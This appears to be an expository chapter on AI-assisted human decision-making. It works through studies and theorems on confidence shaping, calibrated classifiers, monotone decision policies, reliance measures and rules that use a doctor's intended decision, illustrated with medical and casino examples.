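Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask what would happen if someone deliberately raised or lowered a person's confidence. They had 121 people in the UK read short summaries of calls between company managers and analysts, and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Each person made 20 predictions, answering on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise). For each one, they then saw an AI prediction, with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80% assigned at random, and answered again. The slider position is H on a different scale, and self-confidence is its distance from the midpoint.

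The table gives the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's prediction.

| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 23.2% | 42.3% |
| Stated accuracy 51% | 16.0% | 39.8% |
| Stated accuracy 80% | 29.8% | 44.9% |
| AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Confident people were less likely to accept advice from an AI with a stated accuracy of 80% than unconfident people were to accept advice from one little better than a coin flip. From the last two rows, Takayanagi and colleagues calculate that lowering people's confidence when the AI is right would raise acceptance of its advice by 47.6%, and that raising their confidence when it is wrong would cut acceptance by 51.6%. These are relative changes, equal to 13 and 22 percentage points, and they apply only where the person and the AI disagreed. Takayanagi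 and colleagues describe them as potential gains in team performance, but accuracy would rise by much less.

The comparison is also observational, because nobody set the participants' confidence. Confident participants may have had clearer texts or more experience, so people with high H may behave differently from how they would under do(H = high). Besides, choosing the right direction requires knowing whether the AI is right in the case at hand, and anyone who knew that could simply give the answer.

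The experiment did include one real intervention, which was on the wording of the summaries. The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and assigned them at random. Participants were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one, although the correlation between strength of sentiment and confidence was only 0.22. A positive version may also push readers towards predicting a rise, so changing the wording is a crude way to change confidence alone. Simple models that used the text and the person's traits predicted whether confidence would be high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

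### The classifier's confidence

Classifiers usually output a label and a confidence in that label, such as "disease, 80%" or "healthy, 70%". With only two labels, the pair reduces to a single number B, the confidence that Y = 1, which is 0.8 in the first example and 0.3 in the second. The original pair can be recovered from B, since the label is 1 with confidence B when B is above 0.5, and 0 with confidence 1 − B when B is below 0.5.

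Showing a label with its confidence loses no information, but people may react to the label itself. A rise in B from 0.49 to 0.51 is small, but it switches the display from "healthy, 51%" to "disease, 51%".

Most systems compute B from X alone. Developers can then train the classifier on ordinary records, which rarely include the doctor's confidence, and the doctor can see the advice without entering anything first. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez question this practice because a classifier that also uses H may lead to better decisions. One reason is that H contains information about V. Developers can also use H to recalibrate B separately at each level of the doctor's confidence.

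The previous section's patients have identical laboratory values, and a classifier that uses only X displays 0.5 for all of them. Their true disease rate is 0.9 among those who look unwell and 0.1 among the rest. If the doctor reports these rates, a classifier that also uses H can display 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second.

The classifier is now far more accurate, but the doctor learns nothing from it because it only repeats her own judgement. It could even mislead her. If she took 0.9 for an independent second opinion, she would multiply her own odds of 9 to 1 by another 9 to 1 and get 81 to 1, or about 99%, when the true probability is 90%. Using H helps her only when X adds something to what she already knows.

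Adding H to f_B also lets her judgement affect the decision T through the advice B, as well as directly. Raising her confidence would therefore change the advice too. She might learn to exaggerate H to get the number she wants, and developers might have to refit f_B for a colleague who uses the confidence scale differently.

### Other forms of advice

Advice need not be a number, and each form enters the model at a different point.

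| Form of advice | What the doctor receives | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | B | An input to π |
| Bare recommendation | "Test" if B is above a cut-off, otherwise "don't test" | Replaces B in π |
| Delayed recommendation | The same, after she has made a first decision | An input to π, together with her first decision |
| Explanation | The features that most influenced the classifier | Changes how she weighs the features |

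A recommendation given without a probability doesn't show how close the case was, and its cut-off may not suit the doctor. With the first utility function in the previous section, testing was worthwhile from a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. If the system recommends testing only above 50%, a doctor who follows it won't test patients whose probability is between 17% and 50%.

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model three forms of advice within one framework. They represent a person's unaided judgement as a weighted sum of the features, converted to a probability, and each form of advice changes the calculation differently:

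- With immediate advice, the person sees a recommendation and the AI's confidence along with the case. The weights shift towards the recommendation, or away from it if the person distrusts AI, in proportion to the displayed confidence.
- With a delayed recommendation, the analyst first discards any weights that don't fit the person's initial decision, which is a form of abduction. The remaining weights then shift by one amount if the advice agrees with that decision and by another if it disagrees.
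- With an explanation alone, the person judges the highlighted features and the other features separately, then averages the two judgements. The more the explanation redirects attention, the more the highlighted features count.

In a test of the framework, 202 online participants used six features to judge whether patients had diabetes. Some had no assistance, and the rest received immediate advice, delayed advice or explanations from an AI that was 87% accurate. The framework predicted 80.0% of final decisions under immediate advice and 82.5% under delayed advice, compared with 76.8% and 81.2% for the best standard machine-learning model. For explanations, it predicted 71.5%, slightly below the best alternative's 72.8%, so the evidence for that part of the framework is weaker.

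Researchers can observe the person's own judgement only when the advice is delayed. With immediate advice, a doctor may never form an independent view, so researchers can only estimate H, the judgement she would have made without it. Such estimates can be poor. Li and colleagues' model of the average participant correctly predicted only 67% of unaided decisions.

Advice can also come before the doctor has formed any judgement. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies algorithms that select the information a person should use, rather than making a prediction themselves. The most informative selection is not always best, because the person must also be able to use it correctly. A doctor may do better with a simple sign she understands than with a more predictive laboratory value she misreads.

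### What an explanation can add

An explanation derived only from X and the classifier adds no new facts about the patient. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) use adapted causal diagrams to work out when such an explanation can still help. They introduce an operator, show(·), for revealing a quantity to a person. Showing the doctor a prediction makes her belief about it correct, whereas do(·) would change the prediction itself.

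They assume that the displayed prediction is the best the model can make from X, and that the person has no intuitions about the task. They prove that an explanation can help her work out a hidden prediction. If she can already see the prediction, the explanation cannot improve her judgement of the true label Y or of whether the model is wrong, because the explanation is independent of Y given X and the model. Without such intuitions, then, a person with AI cannot outperform both the person alone and the AI alone on a task where people don't already know the answers.

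Their example is an alien who must sort texts by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this word to sport, but cannot tell whether the model is right. A doctor, by contrast, may suspect that a classifier has learned a quirk of its training records if the explanation highlights which hospital took the scan. The explanation helps by prompting her to use knowledge she already has.

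In an experiment, 242 people used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, with the help of AI predictions and explanations that the researchers had constructed. Participants who saw the two features labelled only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. Among the 70 who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement was 91% when the explanation highlighted education and 84% when it highlighted age in a way that contradicted both beliefs. The predictions were identical in both cases, so the explanation caused the seven-point difference. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

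Written advice from a language model can combine a recommendation, a degree of confidence and several reasons. A causal model can represent the advice as a single node whose values are texts, but replacing one text with another may change all three at once. To find out which part influenced the doctor, researchers would have to vary one part and hold the others fixed, much as Takayanagi and colleagues varied the tone of their summaries but kept the facts the same.

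### What the doctor's leaning reveals

Because H depends on V, the doctor's judgement is evidence about features that nobody recorded. Even her intention to test or not provides some of this evidence. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) uses the example of a dishonest casino to show how much an intention can reveal.

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. It knows that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and it sets the chance of winning accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common. Bold marks the machine gamblers naturally choose.

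| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| M2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who play as they please win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires 30%, and inspectors check this by sending gamblers to machines at random. Each machine then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, so the casino passes. Standard algorithms for learning which machine pays best do no better than choosing at random, because both machines have the same average payout rate.

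Gamblers can do much better by playing the machine they don't lean towards. If everybody played M2, 30% would win. Half of them lean towards M2, and they win on it 15% of the time. The other half, who lean towards M1, must therefore win on M2 45% of the time to bring the average to 30%. By the same calculation, those who lean towards M2 would win on M1 45% of the time. Gamblers don't need to know whether they are drunk or which machines are blinking, because their leaning already contains the useful part of that information. The calculation needs data on how gamblers fare when they choose for themselves and how they fare when someone else assigns the machine.

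### Rules that use the intended decision

A doctor's intended decision is usually more helpful than a gambler's. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out that human experts can outperform even a rule learned from a perfect trial if they have information that the trial did not record. They cite other discussions of the problem, including Zhang and Bareinboim (2022). In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) propose a "superoptimal" rule, which chooses the decision with the best expected outcome given both the recorded features X and the decision the doctor intends to make.

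Let Y again be advanced disease in five years. Suppose X divides patients into two equal groups, and the doctor intends to test half of each. The table gives the share who would avoid advanced disease.

| | If tested | If not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, doctor intends to test | 90% | 60% |
| Group 1, doctor intends not to test | 80% | 90% |
| Group 2, doctor intends to test | 80% | 60% |
| Group 2, doctor intends not to test | 80% | 60% |

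In group 1, the doctor recognises which patients will benefit. In group 2, her intention is uninformative and everyone should have the test. On her own, she averages 80%. The best rule that uses only X is to test everybody, which achieves 82.5%. The superoptimal rule is to follow her intention in group 1 and test everybody in group 2, which achieves 85%.

No one can observe this whole table, but a randomised trial and records of the doctor's unaided decisions are enough to find the rule. When she intends not to test, the relevant comparison is between ordinary practice and testing everybody, which differ only for the patients she would leave untested. In group 1, ordinary practice achieves 90% and testing everybody achieves 85%, so the rule leaves her decision unchanged. In group 2, the figures are 70% and 80%, so the rule overrides her decision. When she intends to test, the comparison is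 with testing nobody, which achieves 75% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Both are worse than ordinary practice, so the rule leaves those decisions unchanged too.

The superoptimal rule never has a worse expected outcome than the doctor or the best rule based on X, because copying either is always an option. It does strictly better than the rule based on X only if the best decision in some group depends on what the doctor intends, and strictly better than the doctor only if she should be overruled in some group. If X already contains everything that influences both her intention and the outcome, knowing her intention does not improve the decision. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounding therefore also assumes that the doctor's private observations are of no use for the decision.

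Finding the rule from a trial and past records requires several assumptions:

- Consistency: the outcome in the records is the one that would have followed if a rule had assigned the same decision.
- Positivity: in every group, the doctor tests some patients and not others.
- Known averages: for each group, one can work out the average outcome if everybody were tested and if nobody were. A randomised trial can supply these averages if its patients come from the same population as the records.
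- Stable intentions: in future, the doctor forms her intentions as she did in the records and reports them truthfully.

A trial with three arms (test, no test and doctor's choice) would supply the necessary data by design.

Intentions are coarser evidence than H. In the SCM, the doctor's unaided decision depends only on H and W, and W is independent of the patient, so her intention adds no information about the patient once X and H are known. But ordinary records contain intentions, in the form of past decisions made without advice, whereas someone has to ask the doctor for H.

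Stensrud and colleagues applied their method to data on 13,011 deteriorating patients at 48 British hospitals, where the decision was whether to admit a patient to intensive care within four hours. There was no randomised trial, so they used bed occupancy as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the decision, and affects survival only through it.

| Decisions made by | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
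|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 86% | 85–86% |
| Best rule using recorded features | 93% | 40–100% |
| Superoptimal rule | 97% | 77–100% |
| Superoptimal rule that also uses bed occupancy | 98% | 77–100% |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the intervals are too wide to show that either superoptimal rule would save more patients than the doctors did. Bed occupancy can help because it affects what we can infer from a doctor's intention. If doctors admit everyone when beds are plentiful but only severe cases when beds are scarce, an intention to admit on a busy day is strong evidence that the patient is severely ill.

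In some groups, the best rule may be to do the opposite of what the doctor intends, as in the casino example. Stensrud and colleagues give the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century physician. Doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected complications, and Semmelweis noticed that these women died of fever more often. Physicians were coming to the wards from autopsies without washing their hands. A rule could have sent the women to other wards, but finding the cause was far more valuable.

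The assumption of stable intentions is the hardest to guarantee. A doctor who learns that the rule usually reverses her decisions for some group may start deciding differently, and the old calculation would no longer apply. One could ask her what she would have intended before she heard about the results. Or the screen could show the rule's recommendation for each possible intention, so that she needn't disclose hers. But if she then decides freely, she is not guaranteed to do better than before.

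Repeated decisions make the problem worse. Laurendeau and colleagues argue that once an algorithm controls treatment, doctors have little reason to report their intentions carefully, or even to think about them. They propose "initiation regimes", in which the doctor decides as usual until the algorithm is expected to do better than she would, and the algorithm then takes over permanently. It keeps using the decisions she made while she still controlled treatment, along with her intention at the moment of handover. Under the method's assumptions, the best such regime does at least as well on average as the doctor alone or an algorithm that uses only the recorded features.

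## The decision rule, trust, and why calibrated confidence can mislead

In most assisted decisions no algorithm takes over, and the doctor keeps the last word. One assignment in the model describes how she uses it:

T = π(H, B, W)

The policy π does not take X or V as inputs, so what the doctor noticed about the patient can affect the decision only through the two confidences. The model excludes the case where a doctor sees a surprising number on the screen, goes back to the laboratory values and reads them differently.

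W allows for people not being fully consistent. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and agreed with the original finding that no fixed rule converts the participants' probabilities into their yes-or-no answers.

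Since W is independent of the patient, it carries no information about the disease. Suppose the doctor tests a share q of the patients with confidences h and b. Their average utility is

q × E[u(1,Y) | h, b] + (1 − q) × E[u(0,Y) | h, b].

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at q = 0 or q = 1. Variation due to W therefore never raises average utility. This conclusion undervalues the variation if W is the number of free test slots, because giving the last slot to one patient takes it from the next, and u(T,Y) includes only the current patient's utility.

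### When testing is the better decision

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez place four conditions on the utility function:

- u(1,1) > u(0,1): if the patient has the disease, testing is better than not testing.
- u(0,0) > u(1,0): if the patient is healthy, not testing is better than testing.
- u(1,1) > u(1,0): a test is worth more if the patient has the disease.
- u(0,0) ≥ u(0,1): leaving a patient untested is worth at least as much if the patient is healthy.

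Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, given whatever the doctor knows. Testing is at least as good as not testing when

p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0) ≥ p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0).

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p·[u(1,1) − u(0,1)] ≥ (1 − p)·[u(0,0) − u(1,0)].

The first bracket is the cost of missing a case of the disease, and the second is the cost of testing a healthy patient. Solving for p gives p ≥ c, where

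c = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / ([u(0,0) − u(1,0)] + [u(1,1) − u(0,1)]).

The threshold c is thus the loss from a needless test divided by the sum of the two losses. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, both losses are 1 and c = 1/2. The two utility functions used earlier for the early test give thresholds of 1/6 and 1/11 by the same formula.

The derivation needs only the first two conditions, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues drop the third in their 2026 paper. Dropping it lets the result cover more cases. Suppose utility is the patient's expected years of life: 20 for a healthy untested patient, 19.9 for a healthy tested one, 8 for a patient whose disease the doctor finds and 5 for one whose disease she misses. Then u(1,1) = 8 is far below u(1,0) = 19.9, which violates the third condition. The threshold still exists, at 0.1/3.1, or about 3%.

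If the doctor ignored her own view, a calibrated classifier would give her all the information she needs. The displayed b would equal p, so the best policy would be to test when b is at least c. The problem described below arises only because she also has H.

### Trust as a response to the display

In the model, trust is how the decision responds to B when everything else stays fixed. For a doctor with given values of H and W, it is how her potential decision T(b) changes with the displayed number b.

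Suppose two doctors both have H = 0.4, with W uniform on [0,1]. The first tests when 0.25H + 0.75B ≥ W and the second when 0.75H + 0.25B ≥ W. If the display rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first doctor's probability of testing rises from 25% to 70%, and the second's from 35% to 50%. The first doctor's trust, in this sense, is three times the second's.

If W is independent of both confidences, as the model assumes, a researcher can estimate this response from ordinary records by comparing decisions at different values of B for the same value of H. The researcher would have to randomise what the screen displays if W and H were related, as they are for the cautious doctor in the previous section.

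Questionnaires measure a general attitude toward the AI rather than how its advice changes decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had people guess the colour of a hidden card with an AI's help, then asked how far they agreed with the statement "Overall, I trust the estimates of the AI." A doctor may sincerely agree with such a statement but hardly ever change a decision, and another may distrust the system but follow it when she is short of time. A single answer also cannot describe a doctor who follows the classifier when she is unsure and ignores it when she is confident.

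### Reliance as a rate

Many experiments instead count how often people adopt the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that her final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that her initial decision was different. This excludes cases where her initial decision already matched the recommendation, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI.

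The usual standard for appropriate reliance is to accept the AI's recommendation when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this standard leads to contradictions. When a human with AI does worse than the AI alone, the human seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several such experiments, researchers using this standard traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying on the AI too much. The standard also treats all mistakes alike, even those made when the human and the AI were about equally likely to be right, so nobody could have known which to follow.

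Their alternative starts from an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and picks the better one. Her reliance level is the appropriate one. The gap between her score and a real person's then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

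Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the ideal decision maker would follow the AI in 70 of them. If the doctor also follows it in 70 cases, she has no reliance loss, but her discrimination loss may be large if they are not the same 70.

The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues read earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did accept its answers too often, but this did very little harm to their performance, and most of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision maker gained almost nothing from consulting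 them. Adjusting their reliance on the AI therefore could not have made human and AI together much better than the AI alone.

A reliance level is an average over many cases, and it depends on which cases people disagree about. Trust, as defined in the model, is a property of the policy itself. So the two doctors above could have the same reliance level in different clinics and still respond very differently to the same number.

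### Monotone policies

A monotone policy, under which higher confidence never cancels a test, satisfies the following condition for every value w:

π(h, b, w) ≤ π(h′, b′, w) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

A doctor with such a policy tests when the displayed number passes a cut-off, which may fall but never rises as her own confidence H increases. Testing whenever the classifier's number is above 0.5 is a monotone policy, and so is ignoring that number and testing whenever H is high.

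Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person follows such a policy. Both numbers measure confidence that Y = 1, so raising them with everything else the same seems to give a doctor more reason to test and no reason not to.

People seem to behave this way on average. In the dataset that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed, 471 people made judgements such as whether a text was sarcastic or which American city a photograph showed. They stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. Whatever their initial confidence, they raised it more when the AI's confidence was higher. In the card game, too, the share of final guesses for red rose with both the player's confidence and the AI's.

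These averages don't prove that anyone's policy is monotone, because the definition must hold for each value of W. The second doctor in the first section reverses her rule when the display is low, yet she tests at exactly the same rates as a monotone doctor.

### A calibrated classifier that defeats every monotone policy

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show in their Theorem 3 that there are infinitely many decision processes of the form above, with utilities that meet the four conditions, in which every monotone policy has lower expected utility than the best policy, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the human's confidence is monotone. As in the previous section, monotone confidence means that the disease rate never falls as H rises.

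A small example proves this. The doctor's confidence has three levels, h1 < h2 < h3, and the classifier displays one of three numbers, b1 < b2 < b3. Only six of the nine combinations occur, each in one sixth of patients. Each cell shows the share of patients with that combination who have the disease.

| | b1 = 1/3 | b2 = 0.4 | b3 = 0.6 | All patients at this H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (low) | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
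| h2 (medium) | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| h3 (high) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| All patients at this B | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The bottom row shows that the classifier is calibrated. At b1 the disease rate is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 1/3, at b2 it is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and at b3 it is 0.6, as displayed. In the last column the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.467, so the doctor's confidence is monotone.

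Let a correct decision be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so that c = 1/2. The best policy is to test only in the three cells with a rate of 0.6. It is right 60% of the time in those cells and 80% in the others, which averages 70%.

This policy is not monotone. It tests patients at (h2, b2) but not at (h3, b2), although the doctor's confidence is higher for the second group and the classifier's is the same. It also tests patients at (h3, b1) but not at (h3, b2), where the classifier's confidence is higher.

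A doctor who tests nobody is right for the 60% of patients who are healthy. Testing in a cell with a rate of 0.6 raises the share of right decisions there by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing in a cell with a rate of 0.2 lowers it by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2. A monotone doctor who tests at (h2, b2) or (h3, b1) must also test at (h3, b2) and (h3, b3). If she tests in all four of these cells, she gains 0.2 three times and loses 0.6 once, which leaves her at 60%. If she leaves out (h2, b2) or (h3, b1), she does worse than 60%. Testing at (h1, b1) or (h2, b1) only adds losses. Her best monotone policy is therefore to test only at (h3, b3), which gains 0.2 in one of the six cells and brings her to 63.3%.

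Letting the decision vary with W does not help. For each value of W, a monotone policy is right in at most 63.3% of cases, and since W is independent of the patient, the average over W cannot be higher.

| Policy | Whom the doctor tests | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of her own confidence alone | Nobody | 60% |
| Best use of the classifier alone | Patients at b3 | 63.3% |
| Best monotone policy | Patients at b3 | 63.3% |
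| Best policy of all | Patients at (h3, b1), (h2, b2) and (h3, b3) | 70% |

So a monotone doctor does no better here than the classifier alone, although the two confidences together contain enough information to gain another 6.7 percentage points.

There are infinitely many such examples, because 0.2 and 0.6 can be replaced by any other two rates, one below c and one above, if the displayed numbers are adjusted to match. A single reversal that crosses the threshold is enough. Suppose the disease rate is above c at one pair of confidences and below c at another pair, where one confidence is higher and the other is the same. A monotone doctor must test the second group at least as often as the first, so she could always do better by testing the first group more often or the second less often.

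Whether the doctor loses anything depends on the threshold as well as the reversal. With the early-test utilities that gave c = 1/6, every cell in the table is above the threshold, so the best policy is to test everybody. That policy is monotone, so the doctor loses nothing.

### Right on average, wrong for the patient at hand

When the screen displays 0.4, 40% of the patients have the disease, but the doctor also knows her own confidence. Her confidence is h2 for half of these patients, where the disease rate is 60%, and h3 for the other half, where it is 20%. The displayed 0.4 is the average of these two rates, so it is too low for patients at h2 and too high for patients at h3.

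Among patients for whom the doctor is highly confident (h3), the true disease rates are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 when the displayed numbers are 1/3, 0.4 and 0.6. For these patients, a rise in the displayed number from 1/3 to 0.4 is therefore strong evidence against the disease.

The table could come from a well-built classifier. The three displayed numbers could be the true disease rates for three sets of laboratory results. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the theorem still holds when B equals the true probability of Y = 1 given X, the usual ideal in machine learning. More training data would not help in that case, because the classifier already uses all the information X provides about Y. The reversals come from how H varies among patients with the same X.

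An invented medical example shows how the table could arise. Suppose b2 corresponds to a raised inflammation marker, which either the disease or an ordinary infection can cause. The doctor judges mainly by how unwell patients look. Patients who look very unwell and have a raised marker mostly have an infection, so few have the disease. Patients with a raised marker who look only slightly unwell are less likely to have an infection, so the disease is the more likely cause. If a patient looks very unwell but the marker is normal (b1), an infection is unlikely, and the disease is again a good explanation for how the patient looks.

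This doctor makes a mistake, though, because she can see the laboratory results too but doesn't combine them properly with the patient's appearance. If she did, H would be the true probability of disease given X and V, and the classifier's confidence would add no information. The disease rate at every pair of confidences would then be H, so testing whenever H ≥ c would be both monotone and optimal. Reversals can occur only when the doctor leaves some of the information in X unused, which is also when advice might help her.

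*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) traces a stronger result to the same cause. The result covers any fixed rule that turns several agents' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident agent. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same agent, there is some setting where it is less accurate than every agent.

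The only exception is complete certainty. If a calibrated classifier displays exactly 1, every such patient has the disease, so it is safe to follow the classifier whatever the doctor thinks. A display of 0.95 doesn't make this safe, because 50 of every 1,000 patients who get this number are healthy, and they may be the same 50 whom the doctor believes to be healthy. Peng and colleagues conclude that one safe way to collaborate is for one party to make the decisions and the other to step in only when certain of an error.

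### What the two confidences are worth together

Reliance measures would not detect the loss in the six-cell table. Using only her own confidence, the doctor would test nobody, while the classifier alone would recommend testing only at b3. They disagree only at (h3, b3), where a monotone doctor correctly follows the classifier. In the two cells where she errs, (h3, b1) and (h2, b2), neither would recommend a test. An ideal decision maker who had to choose between their recommendations could not do better than 63.3%.

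Measures of the value of information do detect it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ask how much an ideal decision maker would gain from a new signal if she already had the information in a person's decisions. Applied to the two confidences in the table, the calculation takes one line for each combination:

| Information | Best possible share of right decisions |
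|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| H | 60% |
| B | 63.3% |
| H and B | 70% |

The classifier's confidence, B, raises the best possible score by 3.3 percentage points on its own and by 10 when H is already known. The 10-point gain shows up only if the data include H itself. If the researchers had recorded only that the doctor would have tested nobody, adding B would have raised the best possible score only to 63.3%.

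In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with an AI model that added more to their own information, so the measure has some practical use. But it measures the improvement available to an ideal decision maker, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, acknowledges. A monotone doctor in the six-cell example collects only 3.3 of the 10 points.

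She could also do worse than that. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of advice as the value it adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. The misuse it studies is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap.

Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease, but 40% of those with a certain laboratory result do. The doctor and the classifier both use only this result, so both put the probability at 0.4. With c = 1/2, she should not test. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she squares the odds of 2 to 3 and divides by the odds of 1 to 9 among all patients. She gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and tests. Among patients with this result, the share of right decisions falls from 60% to 40%.

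Advice can harm her even though her policy is monotone throughout. Amin and colleagues show that even people who make this mistake benefit from advice when the overlap is small. When the overlap is intermediate, advice from a weak AI harms them, while advice from a strong AI helps.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that humans with AI perform worse on average than the better of the two alone. Theorem 3 can explain why a team fails to do better than its better member, but not why it does worse. Copying the classifier's recommendation and acting on one's own confidence are both monotone policies, so the best monotone policy is never worse than either. Doing worse requires a further mistake, such as double counting or following the wrong member.

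### Would it be irrational to break monotonicity?

A doctor who knew the six-cell table would have no reason to follow a monotone policy. She would look up the disease rate for each pair of confidences and test when it was at least c. This maximises expected utility, which is how Corvelo Benz and colleagues define the optimal policy. Following a monotone policy instead would be irrational by the ordinary standard of decision theory.

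In the 2023 paper, a "rational" person is someone who takes both confidences at face value, as distinct from an optimal decision maker. According to the paper, a rational person is unlikely to discover the best policy. On this reading, the theorem is about what a person can achieve without knowing how the two confidences combine.

The argument for monotonicity is about intervening on the confidences, but a doctor's decision depends on what they indicate when she observes them. The argument is persuasive partly because the phrase "everything else the same" makes us imagine raising the numbers for one patient. In the model, an intervention that raised H for a patient at (h2, b2) would not change whether that patient is ill. The probability of disease would still be 0.6, and testing would still be right. But a doctor who observes (h3, b2) in ordinary practice has a different kind of patient,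 and only 20% of those patients have the disease.

In one important case the argument is sound. Suppose H and B are independent among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds given h and b = (odds given h) × (odds given b) / (odds before either).

If each confidence is monotone on its own, each factor in the numerator rises with its confidence. The result rises too, so the best policy is monotone. Taking the two numbers at face value amounts to assuming something like this independence. Independence fails in the six-cell table because every patient at b3 is also at h3. It generally fails in real clinics because doctors and classifiers look at many of the same features. But dependence does not always produce a reversal. In the double-counting example, the two confidences are identical and nothing is reversed.

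Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey of methods that combine predictions successfully. These methods either rely on independence or learn from data how the predictions and the outcome vary together. Since nobody can guarantee that a human and an algorithm are independent, they recommend learning from data.

A doctor would need about 140 patients to learn the difference between the table's two cells at b2, where the rates are 0.6 and 0.2. Each cell describes one patient in six, so each would contain about 23 patients, and the difference would be roughly three times its standard error. A realistic table is larger and its reversals are smaller. With 24 equally common cells and a reversal from 0.55 to 0.45, the same standard would require more than 10,000 patients.

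Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. They measure regret, the total utility a learner loses compared with somebody who used the best policy from the start. For any way of learning from n patients, there is some process in which the expected regret is at least of the order of

√(number of levels of H × number of levels of B × n).

Dividing by n gives the average loss per patient, so keeping this loss constant with four times as many cells takes four times as many patients. The result assumes that the doctor finds out whether each patient had the disease. If she finds out only for the patients she tests, the task is harder.

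Breaking monotonicity is therefore risky unless the decision-maker has good records. A doctor who noticed a few surprising cases and started testing less when the displayed confidence rose would usually be reacting to chance.

### How common are such tables?

Theorem 3 shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The fact that there are infinitely many doesn't mean they are common, because each new pair of rates in the same table counts as another case.

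Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured reversals in real data by calculating the largest fall in the rate of Y = 1 from one cell to another in which neither confidence is lower. In the six-cell table, this fall is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

| Data | Largest reversal |
|---|---|
| Card game, four groups of players | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 |
| Naming the city in a photograph | 0.07 |
| Dating a painting | 0.11 |
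| Detecting sarcasm | 0.13 |
| Guessing from census data who earns over $50,000 | 0.67 |

Seven of the eight are at most half the size of the reversal in the theorem's example, and one is larger. These figures probably overstate the true reversals, because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be too big. They also depend on how the data are grouped. For the census task, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had earlier found 0.30 with fewer confidence levels and at least 30 cases per cell. None of the participants was a professional making a decision in their own field, and the researchers designed the card game to produce reversals of different sizes, so we can't use the table to estimate how often doctors face the problem.

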